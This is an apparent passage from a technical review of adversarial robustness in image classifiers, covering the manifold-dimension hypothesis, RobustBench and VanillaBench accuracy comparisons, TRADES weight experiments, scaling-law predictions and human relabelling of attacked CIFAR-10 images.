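In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples exist because networks assign far too many images to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class, such as "cat", as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. If this set fills nearly the whole input space, every image is close to it.

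To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence passes 90%. They then calculate the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions and measure dimension by the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is k. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. For the most robust network, it was still about 250. For an undefended ImageNet network, it was more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real images. The researchers call this mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

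A simplified model treats the set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid randomly placed in D-dimensional space. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid contains the term (D − d)/6, which shrinks as d increases. For CIFAR-10, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50, a distance of about 7. Attacks on undefended networks need changes of only about 0.2, so the model shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

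Salvatore and colleagues report what they call a clear negative correlation between dimension and adversarial accuracy across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. They give no coefficient, and the relationship is loose for individual classes. One network with an adversarial accuracy of 43.21% had dimensions from 1,397 for "dog" to 3,016 for "frog", which is almost as high as in the undefended network. In another network, with an adversarial accuracy of 71.07%, "deer" had a dimension of only 80, and some of its samples looked like deer. Dimension therefore separates very robust networks from undefended ones but would be a poor estimate of adversarial accuracy.

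The sampling method also accounts for part of the high dimension. A million images of pure random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If a tiny change is enough to make a network classify noise as a cat, the samples are still almost pure noise, so their dimension must be high. The high dimension may therefore be another sign of how easily the network's classification changes, rather than a separate cause.

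The 90% threshold would also exclude most real cat images from a robust network's own set for "cat", because robust networks are usually only 60% to 70% confident on real images that they classify correctly. Multiplying the logits by 100 would put nearly every input in some class's set, which could change the measured dimension, but it would leave every radius, and therefore the network's robustness, unchanged.

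### How the explanations fit together

The concentration and separation theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data and define an error differently. Liu warns about this kind of mismatch in definitions. Mahloujifar and colleagues make the same point about their own estimates and the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues describe.

The trade-off theorem and the separation result can't both describe photographs, because classes can't overlap within the budget and also be separated by more than twice the budget. But Tsipras and colleagues also make the weaker claim that networks may rely on weak features even where a robust and accurate classifier exists. This claim is compatible with separated classes and explains why ordinary training, which rewards only clean accuracy, produces small radii.

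Weak features would also explain much of the 2026 evidence. Larger images have more of them, which fits the smaller changes per entry, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, data or network design is the main cause. The classifier that averages 10,000 weak features assigns half the space to each label, so each label's region has all 10,000 dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues object that robust networks shrink the whole set of images they assign to a class and don't merely ignore certain features. Their measurements can't distinguish these explanations, because a network that stopped using weak features would need larger changes to the noise, which alone could lower the measured dimension.

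The explanations differ most clearly on whether better training could eliminate the loss of clean accuracy. If the classes overlap within the perturbation budget, some loss would remain even with unlimited data, but if they are separated, enough data and a good enough training method could in principle remove it.

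## Experiments and surveys that compare clean accuracy with robustness

An undefended WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly and 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Other networks on the leaderboard have nearly the same clean accuracy but very different robustness:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
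| WideResNet-34-10, 2020 defence | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| WideResNet-28-10, 2023 defence | 93.69% | 63.89% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024 defence | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The undefended network still classifies 73.46% of images correctly on a separate RobustBench test with common image corruptions. A network trained for ℓ∞ robustness reaches 81.84% on that test, although its clean accuracy is lower (91.10%).

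According to Bunzel, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 87.49% for all 98 defended networks. This suggests that greater robustness does not always lower clean accuracy. But the top ten also tend to be larger and to have more training data, which could raise both scores and hide a trade-off between them.

### Eighteen ImageNet networks

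An early survey found that more accurate networks were less robust. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 undefended ImageNet networks, among them AlexNet from 2012 (56.9% clean accuracy) and NASNet from 2017 (82.7%). They used 1,000 images, left out each network's own errors, and looked for the smallest change that would produce a randomly chosen wrong label. They summarised the ℓ∞ results with the formula

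distance = 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(clean error rate).

This gives a distance of about 9.6/255 for AlexNet and 2.8/255 for NASNet. The distance shrinks by about 5/255 each time the error rate halves. The pattern was similar on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly.

However, Su and colleagues fitted the formula to only the six networks on the Pareto frontier. A network is on this frontier if no other network is both more accurate and more robust. Higher accuracy always goes with lower robustness along the frontier, because any network that is worse than another on both measures is excluded. Selecting six networks this way would produce a downward trend even if accuracy and robustness were randomly scattered.

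The other networks fit the trade-off less well. One of the MobileNets had only 59.1% clean accuracy but was among the easiest to attack. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper networks were more accurate and also slightly more robust in ℓ∞. The formula also can't hold at higher accuracies, because it gives a distance of zero at 88.2% accuracy, and ImageNet networks have since reached 91.0%.

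The networks also take images of different sizes. Su and colleagues divided ℓ2 distances by the number of pixels to correct for this, but that makes networks with larger inputs look less robust. If an image's width and height double and every entry changes by the same amount as before, the ℓ2 distance doubles while the number of pixels quadruples, so the corrected distance is halved.

### Ten networks that differ only in their seed

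Two networks can differ in robustness even if they have the same design and training data. Training starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines the random choices. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small residual networks on MNIST with ten seeds. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. They did the same for a NASA data set of Mars photographs, in which the network has to detect frost. Some of the results, in percentage points for the standard deviations, are:

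| Data | Budget ε | Mean certified accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 |

Clean accuracy varied by only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars data. Le and Cao call the variance in certified accuracy extreme. They compare it with the improvements of 2.04 to 9.85 points in certified accuracy that 11 papers report without confidence intervals, and conclude that these improvements are unconvincing.

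The 28.9-point spread corresponds to a shift of only about 0.001 in ε, or a quarter of one brightness step, because mean certified accuracy on MNIST falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 added to ε. For example, if one network withstands every change up to 0.0065 on all images and another withstands every change up to 0.0075, their certified accuracies at ε = 0.007 are 0% and 100%, but both are 100% at 0.006 and 0% at 0.008.

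A shift of 0.001 is still about 14% of the budget, so the seed matters. But the ten networks had ordinary training, while the 11 papers study methods designed for certified robustness, which can give much flatter curves. *LipNeXt* (2026), one of the 11, lists an older network of this kind with 71.6% clean accuracy and 49.0% certified accuracy at a budget of 108/255. Its accuracy falls by an average of only 0.05 points for each 0.001 increase in the budget. If the seed changed this network's certified radii by 14%, its certified accuracy at 108/255 would change by about 3 points rather than 29.

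Three points would still exceed the smallest published improvement, so the advice to report confidence intervals is sound. Researchers would have to retrain those networks with several seeds to find out whether the improvements are real.

The contrast with clean accuracy also results partly from the training procedure, because Le and Cao stopped training each MNIST network once it reached 99.4% on the test set. Some of the spread in measured robustness may come from the verifier, since a timeout on an image counts the same as finding an adversarial example.

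The evidence from the Mars data is weaker. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six budgets and 11.8 points at the sixth, and only the 11.8 is compared with published improvements. It is significantly larger than an improvement of 8.5 points (p = 0.046) but not significantly larger than the largest published improvement, 9.85 points (p = 0.17). Testing only the largest of the six values also makes these p-values too small.

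Le and Cao also tested whether a seed that does well on some images does well on new ones. They split the 100 images into halves and correlated the ten networks' results on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 on the Mars data. With ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the Mars result is inconclusive.

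### The accuracy gap in VanillaBench

VanillaBench, which Bunzel published in July 2026, compares the clean accuracy of 186 defended networks from RobustBench with that of undefended ("vanilla") networks. It uses several references:

- The best undefended network on the Papers with Code leaderboard for the same data set.
- The best one up to the year in which the defended network appeared.
- An undefended network of the same architecture or, if Bunzel found no published accuracy for it, of a similar one.

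The table gives the average gap in percentage points. The last column includes only exact matches of architecture.

| Track | Networks | Best | Year-matched | Architecture-matched | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −11.92 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −7.70 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −29.40 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
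| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −17.76 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Some figure captions in the paper contradict these results. According to one caption, every CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy below 64%, but the average in the tables is 87.49%.

Matching by year leaves the gap almost unchanged, because the best undefended CIFAR-10 network had already reached 99.37% in 2019. Matching by architecture reduces the gap by 37% to 55%, depending on the track, since the best undefended networks often have newer designs and have far more training data. Bunzel tried to exclude networks with extra data, but the ImageNet reference stayed at 91.0%. That is the accuracy of CoCa, a network pretrained on billions of outside images, so the filter evidently failed to exclude it.

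The choice of undefended reference matters even more for a single network. The top leaderboard network has 93.68% clean accuracy, which is 5.8 points below the best undefended network but only 1.1 below the undefended one on RobustBench. Matching the architecture still leaves a choice of reference. An undefended WideResNet-28-10 has 96.0% accuracy on VanillaBench but 94.78% on RobustBench, presumably because the two were trained differently.

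The CIFAR-100 figure for matched architectures also seems to contain an error. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-100 network has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below its match. This implies an accuracy of 95.34% for the match, which is exactly the paper's figure for the same substitute network on CIFAR-10. VanillaBench lists 80.75% for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap only 5.6 points. The average over exact matches, 13.96 points, is therefore more credible than 17.47, although it covers only ten networks.

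Even comparing published networks with identical architectures wouldn't isolate the effect of robustness on clean accuracy, because the networks also differ in training data, training time and the weight their designers gave to robustness. One of the CIFAR-10 networks has a clean accuracy of only 44.73%, partly because it was designed to be easy to verify. To isolate the effect, researchers have to train the same network on the same data with and without the defence. PRBench did this with a small residual network, and PGD training lowered its clean accuracy by 11 points.

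### Changing the weight on robustness

TRADES, the form of adversarial training mentioned earlier, has a setting that controls the balance between the two goals. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) defines its loss for an image x with label y as

L(f(x), y) + w · max L(f(x), f(x′)),

where L is the cross-entropy and the maximum is over all altered images x′ within the budget. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for the clean and altered images, whether or not they are correct. With a very large weight w, a network could do well by giving every image the same label.

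The experiment varied only w, with budgets of 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST. Adversarial accuracy is under PGD with 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST:

| Weight w | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, under attack | MNIST, clean | MNIST, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 99.38% | 92.18% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 99.35% | 93.21% |
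| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 99.24% | 95.57% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain in adversarial accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost shrinks as w increases. It is 6.4 points when w rises from 0.1 to 0.2, but only about half a point when w rises from 3 to 5. On MNIST, clean accuracy falls by only 0.25 points over the whole range of w, which the paper suggests is because MNIST is an easier task.

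PGD probably overstates the adversarial accuracies. A larger TRADES network from the same paper scored 56.61% under the 20-step attack and 53.08% under AutoAttack. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that small weights can also cause gradient masking. With w = 1, masking affected one of six training runs on CIFAR-10 and all ten on CIFAR-100. If masking raised the scores at the smallest weights, the true gain from a larger weight would be bigger than the table shows.

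Changing how often the network sees unaltered images in training can also shift the balance between clean accuracy and robustness, though small changes don't always improve one at the expense of the other. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) tested this on networks trained at several perturbation budgets. With more clean images, a ResNet-18's clean accuracy rose from 92.08% to 92.77%, and its accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.45% to 44.85%. A WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy also rose, from 94.19% to 94.56%, but its accuracy at 8/255 fell from 48.27% to 46.63%.

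### More data

With enough training data, much of the trade-off in choosing a TRADES weight disappears. Wu and colleagues, whose vision transformer holds the highest CIFAR-10 score described earlier, trained a smaller version on 50 million synthetic images with different TRADES weights, w. Raising w from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and adversarial accuracy from 71.22% to 70.69%.

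They also varied the share of synthetic images in training. Adversarial accuracy here is under a 40-step PGD attack:

| Share of synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose by about 17 points. Vision transformers need a lot of data, so the gain may be smaller for other designs. RobustBench lists two networks with the WideResNet-70-16 architecture, one from 2020 trained without extra data (85.29% clean, 57.20% under AutoAttack) and one from 2023 trained with 50 million synthetic images (93.25% and 70.69%). The 2023 network scores higher on both measures, though its training also differed in other ways. Croce and colleagues likewise say that extra data clearly helps both scores.

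Larger networks and longer training made the transformers more robust and also raised their clean accuracy, from 94.35% for the smaller transformer after 2,000 epochs to 95.76% for the larger one after 10,000. The best transformer is more accurate on clean images than the undefended WideResNet on RobustBench.

This doesn't prove that the transformer became robust without losing clean accuracy. The undefended WideResNet is smaller, and the transformer might be even more accurate if it were trained on the same synthetic images without attacks. The results do fit Yang and colleagues' view that much of the loss in accuracy comes from imperfect training, not from an unavoidable conflict in the data.

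### A predicted limit

If more data and larger networks keep helping, they might eventually solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far this could go. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images of varying quality. For perfect synthetic images, one of their formulas for the loss is

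L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. The fitted value of E corresponds to an adversarial accuracy of about 90%.

Progress towards this limit would be extremely slow. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training a network to match people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors. Training their best network, the leaderboard's top entry, took just over 10²¹ operations.

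The formulas were useful at smaller scales. According to them, the previous record network was too large for its training data. A network with less than a third as many parameters, trained on more images with the same computation, raised adversarial accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%.

The 90% limit is much less certain, because it comes from extrapolating over nearly nine orders of magnitude. It is also based on one family of architectures and one training method, TRADES with a fixed weight of 5, and a different method could have a different limit.

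### Altered images that people also misclassify

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the limit exists because some altered images no longer show their original class. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and the AI model GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

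On average, the people classified about 64% of the altered images correctly, about 25 percentage points less than for the unaltered ones. If they had also been right on every image the network classified correctly, their accuracy over the whole altered test set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit for networks.

The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network. In one example, the attack altered a picture of a horse so that raters no longer agreed it showed a horse. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

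Without the invalid images, the network's adversarial accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. The network's corrected score is probably too high, because the raters checked only the images the network got wrong. Some of the 7,371 images it got right may also have been unclear, and removing those would lower the score.

The study has other weaknesses. All three people belonged to the research team, and some of the images were hard to recognise even before the attack. The list of invalid images also applies only to this network, because AutoAttack would alter the same photographs differently for another. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary networks.

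Even so, the result casts doubt on the assumption Croce and colleagues state for RobustBench, that a change within the budget doesn't change the correct label. If the label does change, a classifier that agrees with people counts as wrong, like the perfect classifier of grey patches in the earlier example. The result also weakens the argument that the classes must be well separated because people still recognise images altered by 8/255. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured don't rule out such label changes, since an altered image can look like a deer without being close to any particular photograph of a deer.

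### Later work

The predicted limit remains untested because the best result published since then, 74.97% by Wu and colleagues, is far below 90%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeats the estimate and attributes part of the limit to invalid images. It also cites evidence that larger language models are not consistently more robust, so the gains from scale on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other tasks.

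Of the images that the most robust network on the leaderboard got wrong under attack, the raters judged 28% invalid. That result doesn't fit the claim, which Salvatore and colleagues still made in March 2026, that the perturbations that fool networks don't fool people. The claim may be true of attacks on undefended networks, which need only tiny changes.

Researchers are also still looking for ways to lose less clean accuracy. Two leaderboard entries combine a robust network with a more accurate one and reach about 95.2% clean accuracy and 68% to 70% adversarial accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) lists other approaches, such as giving more weight to misclassified training images, adding unlabelled data and changing the set of labels, but still describes the trade-off as hard to handle.
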